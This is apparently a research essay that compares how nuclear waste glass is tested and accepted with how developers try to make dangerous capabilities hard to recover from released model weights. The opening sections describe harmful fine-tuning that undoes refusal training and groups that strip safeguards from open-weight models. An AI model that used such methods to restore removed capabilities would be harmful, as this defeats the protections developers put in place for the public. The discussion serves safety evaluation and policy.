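# Nuclear Waste Immobilisation as a Model for Making Dangerous Capabilities Hard to Recover from Model Weights

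## What is being compared, and why compare them?

Nuclear waste immobilisation turns radioactive waste into a stable solid before disposal, so that it does not spread through the environment. For the most radioactive liquid waste, the solid is usually glass. A plant melts the waste together with glass-forming material, lets the melt set in canisters, and has to show by testing that water leaches the contents out slowly enough. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. A trained model may have a capability that its developer considers too dangerous to share, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and the developer may try to remove it before other people get the model. Those people can then train the model further to try to restore the capability, and there is no agreed test for how hard that is.

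### High-level waste and the glass that holds it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *High-level radioactive waste (HLW)* defines high-level waste as spent reactor fuel, the highly radioactive liquids and solids left over from reprocessing, and anything else the Commission decides needs permanent isolation. Reprocessing extracts uranium and plutonium from spent fuel for reuse, and the leftovers are immobilised in glass. In the United States, these leftovers come mostly from weapons programmes at Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina, and from a former commercial operation at West Valley, New York, according to the NRC's *High-Level Waste*. They still contain traces of uranium and plutonium because extraction never reaches 100%, as Grambow (2019) points out in *Waste forms for actinides*.

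Liquid waste can leak and travel. Vitrification removes that danger by melting the waste with glass-forming material so that it becomes part of a solid glass. Some volatile elements escape during melting and need separate treatment. The rest of the radioactive atoms remain in the glass and decay at the same rate as before, but they can't get out as easily as they could from the liquid.

Engineers call the finished solid a waste form. The National Research Council's *Waste Forms Technology and Performance* (2011), a study for the US Department of Energy, distinguishes two ways a material can hold waste. It can bind the dangerous constituents into its own structure at the atomic scale (chemical incorporation), or it can physically surround them (encapsulation). Glass is attractive partly because it can incorporate the many different elements in high-level waste. Durability also matters, meaning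 resistance to alteration and to the release of elements that comes with it. Release into water that touches the solid is called leaching.

The United States chose borosilicate glass for its defence waste in the 1980s because it was durable enough and practical to manufacture. The National Research Council lists durability as one of several reasons, along with a simple industrial process, long experience in Europe, an adequate share of waste in each batch, and acceptable processing rates and costs. The glass was expected at the time to perform acceptably in any of the rock types being considered for a repository, which included salt, granite and clay.

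The glass is only one of several barriers meant to contain the waste. Disposal plans put it in canisters, behind other engineered barriers, in rock hundreds of metres down. US rules set safety requirements for the disposal system as a whole, and the National Research Council found none that set a performance requirement for the waste form alone. How well the glass performs also depends on where it is buried. Borosilicate glass lasts in many settings, but groundwater low in dissolved silica could degrade it faster. The Council's committee therefore defines qualifying a waste form as demonstrating that it will perform acceptably in a specific disposal facility, and that a plant can keep making it to that standard.

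### Weights, and what training does to them

A large language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The weights contain everything the model has learned, in a form people cannot read directly. A copy of the weights and ordinary software are enough to run the model.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts an enormous body of text well, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including its knowledge of medicine, chemistry and programming, because the text covers those subjects. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a comparatively small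 set of data, is far cheaper. Researchers have adapted capable models with as few as a thousand well-chosen examples.

The developer teaches the model to refuse in the later, cheaper stage of training, using dangerous requests paired with polite refusals until a refusal becomes the likely reply. This changes how the model responds to such requests but doesn't target the underlying knowledge.

The best evidence that the knowledge survives is that very little further training is needed to undo the refusal. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews experiments in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Training on harmless, commonly used datasets can also weaken it unintentionally. A few examples cannot teach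 a field of science, so a model that gives expert answers after such brief training already had most of the knowledge.

### What it would mean to remove a capability

Capability removal is any change to a model or its training that is meant to leave the model without some chosen knowledge or skill while keeping the rest intact. Developers can try this in two ways. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses the chosen material, and data filtering leaves that material out of the training text.

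As a harmless example, suppose a company wants to publish a general-purpose model without medical knowledge, because it doesn't want people to treat illnesses at home using the model's advice. The company might mean at least three things by "without medical knowledge".

Making a capability hard to recover might mean only that the model will not answer. For example, someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take, and the model replies that it does not discuss medicine. Refusal training is enough to achieve this, but it leaves the information about the dose in the weights.

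It might mean that the model cannot answer as released. The company's testers rephrase the question, switch languages, and give the model a multiple-choice medical exam, on which it does no better than guessing. This is a much stronger result, but it doesn't prove that the medical knowledge is gone, because a model can fail every question while its weights still hold most of what it would need to pass. Tse and colleagues write that tests using only inputs and outputs give a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour. The testers have to change the weights to find out what someone could extract from them.

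Or the company might mean that nobody can easily make the model answer. In this case, the person asking has a copy of the weights, some medical textbooks and some rented chips. The relevant measure is how much data, computation, time and skill they would need to bring the exam score back up to a stated level. Tamper resistance is the general term for how much work it takes to undo a safeguard when one can change the weights.

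Safeguards can make a dangerous capability harder to recover from a model's weights, but not impossible. Medical textbooks are on sale, for example, and any model that can learn can learn medicine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) accept in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Vitrification has a roughly similar, modest aim, since the glass that holds the waste can still dissolve.

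*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of forgetting, under which the altered system should neither exhibit nor retain the unwanted knowledge, and its performance on unrelated tasks should not suffer. An exam can check what a model exhibits, but it is harder to establish what the model retains, since nobody can look through the weights and find the pharmacology. Testers can measure how quickly the pharmacology comes back under training, which is a large part of the case for judging forgetting by how hard the knowledge is to recover.

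Two difficulties remain even if a removed capability is hard to recover from the weights. First, Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild the capability from harmless knowledge it kept. The company's model still knows chemistry and biology, and a strong enough reasoner could work out some medicine from those. The company could remove them too, but the model would then be much less useful. Second, a user can paste a chapter of a medical textbook into the conversation. Tse and colleagues note that filtering limits what a model knows but does not stop it from using information a user supplies. Difficulty of recovery from the weights is therefore only partial evidence of what a determined person with a library can do with the model.

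### Who gets the weights, and why nobody can take them back

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and change. Most are not fully open source, because the developer keeps the training data and code private. Publishing weights is useful because outside researchers can examine the model, and organisations can run it on sensitive data without sending that data to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the typical lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones at only several months, so a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open-weight one.

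A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, and close accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can switch off the filters and has no account for the company to close, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights themselves.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might work around a model's safeguards into four groups. Ordinary users do not change weights and rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune with public software on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money, computing power and private data on the scale of a developer's own team. The very largest models require more computation than most people have, so the risk there comes mainly from the last group. But one capable team can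 strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so the recovery work has to be done only once. This already happens, at least for refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Theft is the other way for weights to get out. No case had been confirmed and publicly documented by the end of 2025, but a thief would have a closed model without the filters its developer runs around it. Capability removal would matter in that case too, if the developer had applied it to the stolen copy.

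A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies already on other people's machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight policy in several jurisdictions, treats the impossibility of recall as one of the risks that current governance frameworks are not equipped to address. Any evidence meant to inform the decision to release a model therefore has to exist before the release.

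### The question

US producers of nuclear waste glass must supply evidence that the glass is stable "against attack by water", as Jantzen and Bibler put it in *The Product Consistency Test (PCT)*. They do this with a short leach test that compares the glass with a benchmark glass. Could a developer or a regulator similarly accept a set of model weights on evidence that dangerous capabilities are hard to recover by fine-tuning?

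Answering the question requires specifying a capability, the level at which it counts as recovered, and an attack family, meaning the set of modification methods and budgets the claim covers. The question is then whether a test done before release could show that recovery would take more than a stated amount of resources. The answer might be no because current removal methods are too weak to pass, which better methods could fix. It might also be no because passing would be weak evidence about what attackers will manage later, and better removal methods would not help with that.

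The nuclear case is appealing because people working on it have already had to make a similar decision. According to the National Research Council, waste form tests measure release over days to months, while the models built on them have to cover between a thousand and a million years. The obvious worry about the comparison is that people trying to recover a capability will look for weak points, unlike water acting on a waste form.

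Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but they usually concern weapons and the materials for them. The closest published comparison is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues for controls on computer chips by likening training a model to enriching uranium. It also acknowledges that the release of model weights has "no obvious parallels" in nuclear proliferation. *Natural Language Embeddings of Synthesis and Testing conditions Enhance Glass Dissolution Prediction* (2026) uses machine learning to predict how waste glass dissolves, which is an application of AI to nuclear waste rather than a comparison between them. No published work appears to compare the qualification of waste glass with the removal of capabilities from weights, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures.

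The nuclear side of the comparison cannot rely on leach tests alone. Grambow mentions proposals to immobilise surplus weapons plutonium in glass to make it resistant to proliferation. The threat there is someone who wants to recover the plutonium, and slow leaching in groundwater is poor evidence of how hard recovery would be.

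## How does glass hold radioactive waste, and how does water get it out?

Waste glass leaches slowly because the waste is part of the glass. Water can remove it only by exchanging ions with the glass or dissolving the glass, and under most conditions both processes slow over time. Anyone assessing a repository needs to know how much they slow and whether they stay slow.

### How waste becomes part of the glass

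Silica, a compound of silicon and oxygen, makes up about half the weight of Savannah River's waste glass. Each silicon atom bonds to the oxygen atoms around it, and most of those oxygens also bond to a second silicon atom. These bridging oxygens join the silicon into a continuous network. Aluminium and boron, which gives borosilicate glass its name, can take silicon's place in the network, but sodium and lithium cannot. Thorpe, Neeway and colleagues (2021), in *Forty years of durability assessment of nuclear waste glass by standard methods*, class sodium and lithium as network modifiers, which attach by ionic bonds to oxygens that have only one neighbour in the network.

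Unlike a crystal, the network has no repeating pattern, so it can take in atoms of many sizes and charges. Aluminium from the waste can join the network, while caesium, which is chemically similar to sodium, sits beside the network as sodium does.

In a typical batch, made at Savannah River in 1980, workers washed and dried sludge from a waste tank, mixed it with frit (ground glass-forming material) and melted the mixture at 1,150 °C. About 31% of the finished glass by weight came from the waste, according to *Performance of a Buried Radioactive High Level Waste (HLW) Glass*, in which Jantzen, Kaplan and colleagues studied a piece of the glass that had spent years underground.

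The waste is spread through the glass atom by atom, so a crack in the block exposes more surface, but that surface is still glass. If the waste were only encapsulated, a crack in the casing would let water reach bare waste.

The glass network can hold only a limited amount of waste, typically 15 to 30% by weight in borosilicate glasses, depending on which elements the waste contains. Beyond that limit, or if the glass cools slowly, some of the material can separate out as crystals. Some crystals, such as certain spinels, have little effect on durability, but nepheline, a mineral of sodium, aluminium and silicon, can reduce it considerably. Reiser, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Testing of High S Matrix Glasses to Expand DFHLW Glass Compositional Ranges*, made 50 glasses for Hanford waste, some with compositions deliberately outside the usual limits. After slow cooling, only five were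 free of crystals, though just one contained nepheline. In a good product, most of the waste is part of the glass, but plants have to control the recipe to keep it that way.

### What water does to the glass

Two reactions begin when water touches the glass. In ion exchange, hydrogen ions from the water swap places with sodium, lithium and other loosely attached ions near the surface. For sodium the net reaction is:

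Si–O–Na + H₂O → Si–OH + Na⁺ + OH⁻

The silicon stays where it is. The hydroxide ion (OH⁻) makes the water more alkaline, which matters because strongly alkaline water dissolves silica more readily. In hydrolysis, water breaks the bridges of the network itself:

Si–O–Si + H₂O → Si–OH + HO–Si

Once water has broken all the bridges holding a silicon atom, the atom dissolves and the waste atoms around it come loose. Ion exchange is fast but soon uses up the exchangeable ions at the surface. After that, hydrolysis determines how fast the glass releases waste.

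Glass scientists call this early period stage I. The forward rate is how fast the network dissolves in water so dilute that the material already dissolved doesn't affect the rate. Experimenters measure it by passing fresh water over the glass, or by putting a small piece of glass in a large volume of water. Many papers call the forward rate the initial rate, but Thorpe and colleagues reserve that term for the rate in the first part of a test, when the water may no longer be fully dilute.

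Water around buried glass usually moves slowly, so dissolved silica builds up in it. As the water approaches saturation, silica dissolves less readily. Some of the loosened silica also links up again at the surface and forms a gel layer. Water has to pass through this layer to reach fresh glass, and elements from the glass have to pass through it to get out. The slowing that comes with such a layer is called passivation. Gin, Jollivet and colleagues (2015), in *Origin and consequences of silicate glass passivation by surface layers*, found that the layer on a simplified waste glass acted as a molecular sieve, with openings smaller than a nanometre.

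*Dynamics of self-reorganization explains passivation of silicate glasses* puts the drop in corrosion rate at a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000. In stage II, which follows, corrosion continues at a low residual rate because glass and water never reach equilibrium, as Gin (2026) points out in *Aqueous alteration of Silicate*.

In some experiments, corrosion speeds up again after a long slow period. This acceleration, called stage III, usually accompanies the growth of zeolites, which are crystalline minerals containing aluminium, silicon and oxygen.

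### The rate law

Thorpe and colleagues give the usual equation for the dissolution rate as follows:

**rᵢ = k₀ · νᵢ · a^(±η) · exp(−Eₐ/RT) · [1 − (Q/K)^σ]**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rᵢ | dissolution rate based on element i, in grams per square metre per day |
| k₀ | intrinsic rate constant of the glass, in the same units |
| νᵢ | stoichiometric coefficient of element i, which accounts for its proportion in the glass |
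| a | activity (effective concentration) of hydrogen ions, a measure of acidity |
| η | strength of the dependence on acidity; the exponent is negative in alkaline water |
| Eₐ | apparent activation energy, in joules per mole |
| R | ideal gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin |
| T | absolute temperature, in kelvin |
| Q | ion activity product, a measure of how much of the rate-controlling material the water already holds |
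| K | pseudo-equilibrium constant, the value of Q at which the reaction would stop |
| σ | Temkin coefficient, which researchers take to be 1 for borosilicate glass |

The terms before the square bracket give the forward rate, which depends on the glass, the temperature and the acidity of the water. The bracket accounts for what has already dissolved. In pure water Q is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the glass dissolves at the forward rate. As silica builds up, Q approaches K and the bracket shrinks towards zero.

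The forward rate rises steeply with temperature. Experiments on the International Simple Glass, a six-component glass that laboratories use for comparison, give activation energies of roughly 70 to 80 kilojoules per mole in alkaline water. At 77 kilojoules per mole, the equation gives a forward rate about 60 times higher at 90 °C, a common test temperature, than at 40 °C. The rate also depends on pH, and silicate glass usually dissolves most slowly between pH 7 and 9.

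The equation has two known gaps. It leaves out ion exchange, so it doesn't describe the first period of contact with water, and it gives a rate of zero when the water is saturated, although real glass keeps corroding. The model for Hanford's low-activity waste adds a constant rate of ion exchange to address this. The French GRAAL model adds an altered layer that limits how fast material can diffuse out of the glass.

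### From grams to millimetres

Glass that loses 1 gram per square metre per day loses 365 grams per square metre in a year. At a density of 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre, which is realistic because the 50 glasses that Reiser and colleagues made ranged from 2.49 to 2.74, that is a layer about 0.135 mm thick. At one ten-thousandth of that rate, the glass would take 10,000 years to lose the same layer.

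Measured rates cover much of this range. Wiley (1979) leached borosilicate glass containing real Savannah River waste in still, distilled water, and calculated the rate of glass loss from the strontium, caesium and plutonium released. The rate fell by about a factor of 1,000 between the start of the test and day 100. Ojovan, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Corrosion of low level vitrified radioactive waste in a loamy soil*, examined a Russian glass known as K-26 after 16 years in the ground. The table converts these rates to depths using a density of 2.7. The last column assumes that each rate stays constant, although the measured rates did not.

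| Measurement | Rate (g per m² per day) | Depth per year | Depth in 10,000 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round number for comparison | 1 | 0.135 mm | 1.35 m |
| Wiley, start of test | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.4 to 14 µm | 14 to 135 mm |
| Wiley, after two weeks | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.014 to 0.14 µm | 0.14 to 1.4 mm |
| Wiley, after 100 days | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.0014 to 0.014 µm | 0.014 to 0.14 mm |
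| Ojovan and colleagues, after 16 years | 0.0022 | 0.3 µm | 3 mm |

After 16 years, the Russian glass was still corroding at least 20 times faster than Wiley's glass was after 100 days. The Russian glass contained far more sodium than typical Savannah River glass, and it lay in soil with natural groundwater instead of in a laboratory vessel. The comparison is therefore loose, but it shows that a low corrosion rate in a short static test may not predict how fast a different glass corrodes in the ground.

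### What keeps the rate low?

Researchers agree that corrosion slows down, but they disagree about what limits it afterwards. In one account, water moves into the glass, mobile elements such as boron and sodium move out, and the remaining silica rearranges itself in place. In the other, the glass dissolves completely at a sharp front and silica from the solution immediately precipitates as a new layer. Experimenters can help distinguish the two by adding a rare isotope of silicon to the water. A layer that precipitated from the water should contain the isotope, while one that rearranged in place should contain very little.

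Gin and colleagues found that the glass rearranged in place, while other groups have found the sharp interface that the dissolution account predicts. Lecture slides from SUMGLASS (2023) cover both sets of evidence and an experiment in which a single glass went through both processes. They conclude that "no universal mechanism exists".

More recent work has used boron isotopes to study diffusion. Light boron diffuses slightly faster than heavy boron, so diffusion through a layer should change the mix of isotopes in the water. *Diffusive processes in aqueous glass dissolution* reports significant diffusion in the later stages of dissolving a simplified waste glass and no sign of it at the start. A 2025 experiment used the same method to compare two glasses and found that composition affects how the protective layer forms, according to TranSpread's *Boron isotopes reveal how waste glasses dissolve*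 (2025). In *Mechanistic insights on the alteration of nuclear waste glass*, Frugier (2025) was still working on how models should describe the layer.

Gin's 2026 review nevertheless calls the mechanisms of degradation well understood. This is fair for the reactions involved and the conditions that speed them up or slow them down, but harder to accept for which process controls the rate in a given glass after a thousand years.

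Predictions of how much glass will alter depend heavily on whether the altered layer slows the reaction. Suppose the layer grows 1 µm thick in its first year. If diffusion through the thickening layer limits the rate, the thickness grows with the square root of time and reaches 100 µm after 10,000 years. If the rate never falls, it reaches 10 mm. Long experiments don't fully settle which prediction is closer. Thorpe and colleagues review static tests at 50 °C in which the rate was still falling after 454 days, and they ask whether the term "residual rate" needs a better definition.

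### When can fast corrosion return?

The leading explanation of stage III is that growing zeolites take silica out of the water. The water is then no longer saturated, so more glass dissolves. Zeolites may also destabilise the protective gel. In at least one apparent case of stage III, the cause was instead cracks that had opened and exposed fresh glass.

Gel layers rich in iron tend to age into clays, which allow corrosion to stay slow, while layers rich in aluminium are more likely to turn into zeolites, especially in alkaline water. Jantzen and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a Belgian glass with 18.1% aluminium oxide formed analcime, a zeolite, and corroded faster. A second glass, with 1.2%, formed no analcime.

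Stage III can take months or years to begin, so experimenters often add zeolite crystals as seeds. In *Multi-glass investigation of Stage III glass dissolution behavior*, Parruzot, Ryan and colleagues (2019) seeded three high-level waste glasses and produced stage III at temperatures as low as 22 °C. Just after seeding, the glasses corroded at 0.0058 to 0.023 grams per square metre per day, or roughly 0.8 to 3 µm a year. The acceleration was temporary, though it sometimes recurred. Parruzot, Crum and colleagues (2022) found that zeolite growth controlled the dissolution rate under some conditions, while under others the corroding glass limited the growth of the zeolites.

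Seeding shows what happens once zeolites are present, but not when they would form unaided in cool, near-neutral groundwater, which is the case that matters for many repositories. Some evidence suggests they might not form there. In seeded tests on the International Simple Glass at 90 °C, the acceleration weakened as the pH fell and became undetectable at around pH 9. In *Dissolution of simulated nuclear waste glass at high surface area*, the glass had a very large surface area and the water started out hot and strongly alkaline. These conditions should favour stage III, but the pH dropped below the level zeolites needed, and corrosion did not speed up again.

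*Glass Degradation in Performance Assessment Models* (2015) identified the trigger for stage III and the corrosion rate that follows as the parts of a glass model that matter most for long-term predictions, and noted that the mechanism behind each was not understood. *In-situ Monitoring of Seeded and Unseeded Stage III Corrosion using Raman Spectroscopy* (2019) still called stage III a major uncertainty, mainly because little was known about how fast the crystals grow. Later experiments have narrowed the conditions under which stage III is likely but have not produced a dependable way to predict when it will start.

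### How can anyone predict thousands of years?

Even a ten-year test is difficult to run. Thorpe and colleagues mention short employment contracts, student projects of three to five years, and equipment that wears out. Predictions therefore have to combine a model of the mechanism with faster tests and any evidence from older glass. ASTM C1174, the US standard practice for this kind of prediction, sets out a sequence in which users define the problem, run tests, build a model and then confirm it. Jantzen and Bibler treat leach test results as one part of the larger body of data used in that approach. A sensible aim, in the words of *Current Understanding And Remaining Challenges In Modeling Long-Term Degradation*, is to understand the processes well enough "to estimate or bound" how the glass performs.

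Experimenters speed up corrosion by heating the water, changing its acidity or crushing the glass. Crushing gives the glass a large surface relative to the volume of water, so silica builds up in the water quickly. Experimenters often compare such tests by multiplying the surface area per volume of water by the time, written (SA/V)·t. Under this rule, a test with 100 times as much surface per volume should reach the same point in a hundredth of the time.

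The rule is only approximate. Thorpe and colleagues cite tests on a French reference glass, SON68, at 90 °C. The residual rate began after 365 days with 12 square metres of glass per cubic metre of water, after 100 days with 80, and after 10 days with 2,000. If the rule were exact, (SA/V)·t would be the same in each test, but it was 4,380, 8,000 and 20,000. Scaling from the first test to the last would have predicted that the residual rate would begin after about two days instead of ten.

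More seriously, Jantzen and colleagues report that the scaling works only up to about 20,000 with time in days, after which the mechanism may change for some glasses and fast corrosion can return. The seven-day PCT reaches about 14,000, but buried glass with one square metre of surface per cubic metre of still water would pass 20,000 in about 55 years. Stage III would not necessarily begin then, because cooler water would delay the reactions and flowing water would change them. Even so, most of the period that a repository has to cover lies beyond the range in which the simple scaling is known to work.

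### Glass that has been in the ground

Burial experiments test whether laboratory predictions hold in real soil. In 1981, researchers at Savannah River buried a cylinder of the 1980 glass, 1.3 cm wide and 1.3 cm long, in a lysimeter, a container of soil that collects the water draining through it. They left it there for about 15 years, exposed to natural rainfall until they capped the lysimeter after 11 years to keep most of the water out. At the end of the 15 years, they took a core containing the glass and kept it in a cooler at 16 °C, still in contact with moist sediment, for the last nine of the experiment's 24 years.

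Jantzen and colleagues found an altered layer on the glass up to about 8 µm thick, with occasional patches of 32 µm. They detected no leached plutonium in the sediment. Less than 0.5% of the caesium and strontium had left the glass, and more than 99% of what escaped was within 8 cm of the glass. The release of radioactivity slowed roughly as a diffusion process would. Their estimate that 2.5% of the glass had altered is too high because it converts 8 µm to 0.008 cm instead of 0.0008 cm. An 8 µm layer over the whole cylinder is about 0.4% of its volume, which fits the caesium loss much better.

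Other burials gave mostly similar results. At Chalk River in Canada, researchers dug up glass blocks in 1978 after 18 or 19 years and found that they had leached about 100 times more slowly than laboratory tests had predicted. At Mol in Belgium, three of four glasses kept for years in clay at 90 °C developed layers 200 to 600 µm thick, as expected at the higher temperature. The fourth had almost no layer, but this is not good evidence of durability, because the glass was rich in aluminium and appears to have dissolved evenly, leaving little behind. Jantzen and colleagues' model also predicts that this glass will eventually return to fast corrosion.

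People have made alkali borosilicate glass for only a little over 100 years, so to study longer periods researchers use older materials that are less similar to waste glass, such as volcanic glass, archaeological glass and the melted stone of a 3,000-year-old hillfort. Basalt glass is especially useful because it contains iron and forms iron-rich clays as it alters, as many waste glasses do. Marcial, Chesnutt and Neeway (2025), in *Alteration of archeological and natural analogs for radioactive waste glass*, compare glasses buried for tens to thousands of years in different climates to help judge glass for roughly 200,000 cubic metres of Hanford waste. *Natural glass alteration under a hyperalkaline condition for about 4000 years* covers the harsher case of very alkaline water.

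Old glass differs in composition from waste glass, and the older the sample, the less anyone knows about the water it was exposed to. It can show that the processes in a model also happen in nature over thousands of years, but it can't be used to determine the rate for a particular canister. The Savannah River cylinder is a better match in composition, but 24 years is only 0.24% of 10,000 years, and an iron-rich glass would be unlikely to reach stage III in that time at ordinary soil temperature.

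### The forward rate as an upper bound

Safety assessors can avoid many of these disputes by assuming that the glass always dissolves at the forward rate. Thorpe and colleagues report that countries have done this because they cannot yet predict the long-term rate with confidence. If a repository is safe on that assumption, it doesn't matter much whether diffusion or saturation slows the dissolution.

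According to the rate law, the glass cannot later dissolve faster than the forward rate. Dissolved material can only reduce the bracket below 1, and the altered layer, if it has any effect, slows the reaction further. Stage III undoes some of this protection, because zeolites can take silica out of the water, which brings the bracket back towards 1, and can destroy the gel, which exposes the glass underneath. At worst, this leaves bare glass in dilute water, the condition in which experimenters measure the forward rate.

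Experiments support the forward rate as an upper bound on stage III. *Acceleration of Glass Alteration Rates Induced by Zeolite Seeds at Controlled pH* found that, with zeolite seeds at fixed pH values between 9.5 and 11.5, stage III rates rose with pH but stayed between the residual and forward rates. Thorpe and colleagues similarly conclude that the forward rate is probably the fastest possible for the International Simple Glass. Jantzen and colleagues describe stage III as a return to the forward rate, which would still not exceed the bound. In the Belgian experiment they cite, analcime grew too slowly to bring the rate all the way back.

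However, the bound holds only for the conditions under which the forward rate was measured. A rate measured at 40 °C and pH 8 doesn't cover glass later exposed to hotter or more alkaline water, so an assessment needs the rate for the worst plausible conditions. The rate is also per square metre, so new cracks increase the total amount dissolved by adding surface area. Two common methods of measuring the rate have given results for the same glass that differ by a factor of 2 to 7. Ion exchange can release mobile elements before the network dissolves, and minerals that form if steam reaches the glass before liquid water does may dissolve quickly once the water arrives. The effect of radiation is also uncertain, because some studies of radioactive glass found much faster degradation and others found little or no change.

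Under those conditions, the forward rate is a well-supported but very pessimistic upper limit on how fast water dissolves a given area of the glass network. At 1 gram per square metre per day, water would remove 1.35 m of glass in 10,000 years. That is more than the width of a canister, so the safety argument would then rest on the other barriers.

Such a limit exists because a laboratory can recreate the conditions in which water dissolves the glass fastest before the glass is buried. A comparable limit for model weights would need a test before release at least as severe as anything an attacker might later try.

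## How is a waste glass tested and accepted?

US producers test waste glass by leaving crushed samples in hot water for a week and measuring what dissolves. This procedure, the Product Consistency Test (PCT), is meant to show that the durability of a plant's glass stays consistent. A glass passes if it releases less boron, lithium and sodium than a benchmark glass. The test does not predict how the glass will perform in a repository. When work on the test began, the United States had not chosen a repository site, so producers needed another way to show that their glass was acceptable.

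### Specifications before a repository

In the 1980s Savannah River had about 100 million litres of high-level waste in steel tanks. The Defense Waste Processing Facility, which would vitrify the waste, was due to start up in 1990, well before anyone expected to license a repository. According to the plant's draft compliance plan (Defense Waste Processing Facility, 1988), the Department of Energy dealt with this gap through a committee of waste producers and repository planners, which wrote minimum requirements for the glass and its canister. These became the Waste Acceptance Product Specifications (WAPS).

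The draft of April 1986, which the NRC reviewed, had to suit three candidate rock types: basalt, salt, and tuff (compacted volcanic ash). Some requirements were easy to set for all three, such as a maximum canister weight of 3,000 kg. But how much radioactive material a glass may release depends on the site and on how much containment the other barriers provide. The committee could not set one limit for every repository, so it left the release tests to be determined later.

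In its comments on the draft, the NRC said nobody had substantiated the committee's assumption that glass would keep its release properties as long as its structure and composition did not change. It also objected to a drop test in which a canister had to survive a seven-metre fall onto a flat surface. A canister might land on a sharp corner, so the test did not cover the worst credible accident.

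The committee revised the specifications after the government narrowed its search to a single site in Nevada, but they would not become final until that site was licensed. By 1993, specification 1.3 covered product consistency instead of release, and it required producers to compare their glass with a benchmark glass using the PCT. This allowed production to start, because a laboratory can compare two glasses without knowing where either will be buried. Savannah River began vitrifying radioactive waste in 1996, about 12 years before the first application for a repository licence.

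### What the test had to do

Work on the PCT began at the Savannah River Laboratory in 1986. The developers wanted a result that depended on the glass rather than the site. Some existing tests imitated repository conditions or used fast-flowing water, so their results depended mainly on the water's chemistry or flow rate. Such tests help predict performance at a particular site but are poor at showing whether a plant's product has changed.

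The test also had to be quick. The plant needed results from thousands of samples before it opened, and would then have to keep testing for at least 25 years. Jantzen and Bibler point out that a long test also leaves more time for something to go wrong, such as a power cut. Operators would handle radioactive samples with mechanical arms inside shielded cells, so each step had to be simple. The results had to be precise enough that good and bad glasses would rarely be mistaken for each other, and the people planning the repository had to accept them.

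No existing test met all these criteria. Tests for commercial glass took between an hour and two days, while the standard nuclear ones took about 28 days. The tests ran at anywhere from room temperature to 121 °C. The closest match was a nuclear test called MCC-3, which keeps crushed glass in constantly agitated water. The developers shortened it and tried it without the agitation.

### Seven days in hot water

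ASTM, which publishes technical standards, adopted the PCT in 1994. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Determining Chemical Durability of Nuclear, Hazardous, and Mixed* (2021) contains the current version, which has two methods. Producers use Method A to check their product.

An operator crushes the glass, sieves it to get grains between 0.075 and 0.150 mm across, and washes off any dust. The operator puts at least a gram of these grains into a stainless steel vessel with 10 cm³ of highly purified water per gram of glass, then seals the vessel and keeps it at 90 ± 2 °C for seven days without stirring. After it cools, the operator measures the pH, filters the water and sends it for chemical analysis.

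Laboratories run the test on three samples of each glass, alongside three samples of a reference glass whose behaviour is known. If the reference glass gives an unusual result, something has probably gone wrong with the procedure. They also run vessels containing only water to detect contamination.

Method B lets researchers study how a glass behaves with other test durations, temperatures, grain sizes and liquids, including groundwater and brine. ASTM does not allow it as a consistency test for the production of high-level waste glass, where results are only comparable if everyone uses the same conditions.

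The raw result is a concentration, such as milligrams of boron per litre of water. This can mislead, because a glass containing twice as much boron will release twice as much while dissolving at the same rate. Laboratories therefore divide the concentration by the element's share of the glass:

**NCᵢ = Cᵢ / fᵢ**

Here Cᵢ is the concentration of element i in the water, in grams per litre, and fᵢ is its mass fraction in the glass. The normalised release, NCᵢ, is the mass of glass that would have to dissolve completely in each litre of water to supply that much of the element.

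Suppose the water contains 30 mg of boron per litre and the glass is 3% boron by mass. The normalised release is 0.030 g/L divided by 0.03, or 1 gram of glass per litre. Each litre of water is in contact with 100 grams of glass, so the glass has lost 1% of its boron.

Dividing the release per litre by the area of glass in contact with each litre of water gives the release per square metre. A gram of these grains has a surface area of about 200 cm², so each litre is in contact with about 2 square metres of glass (2,000 square metres per cubic metre of water). The glass in the example has released about 0.5 grams per square metre, an average of 0.07 grams per square metre per day over the week.

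### Do different laboratories get the same answer?

A pass mark is of little use unless different people get similar results from the test. Jantzen and Bibler describe a first trial in 1987, when three researchers at Savannah River tested three glasses. One glass was uniform, one had separated into different glassy phases, and one had partly crystallised. The researchers could rank the glasses consistently after one day, but the results were most precise after seven days. Repeat tests by the same person then varied by 2 to 3%, and results from different people varied by 5 to 7%.

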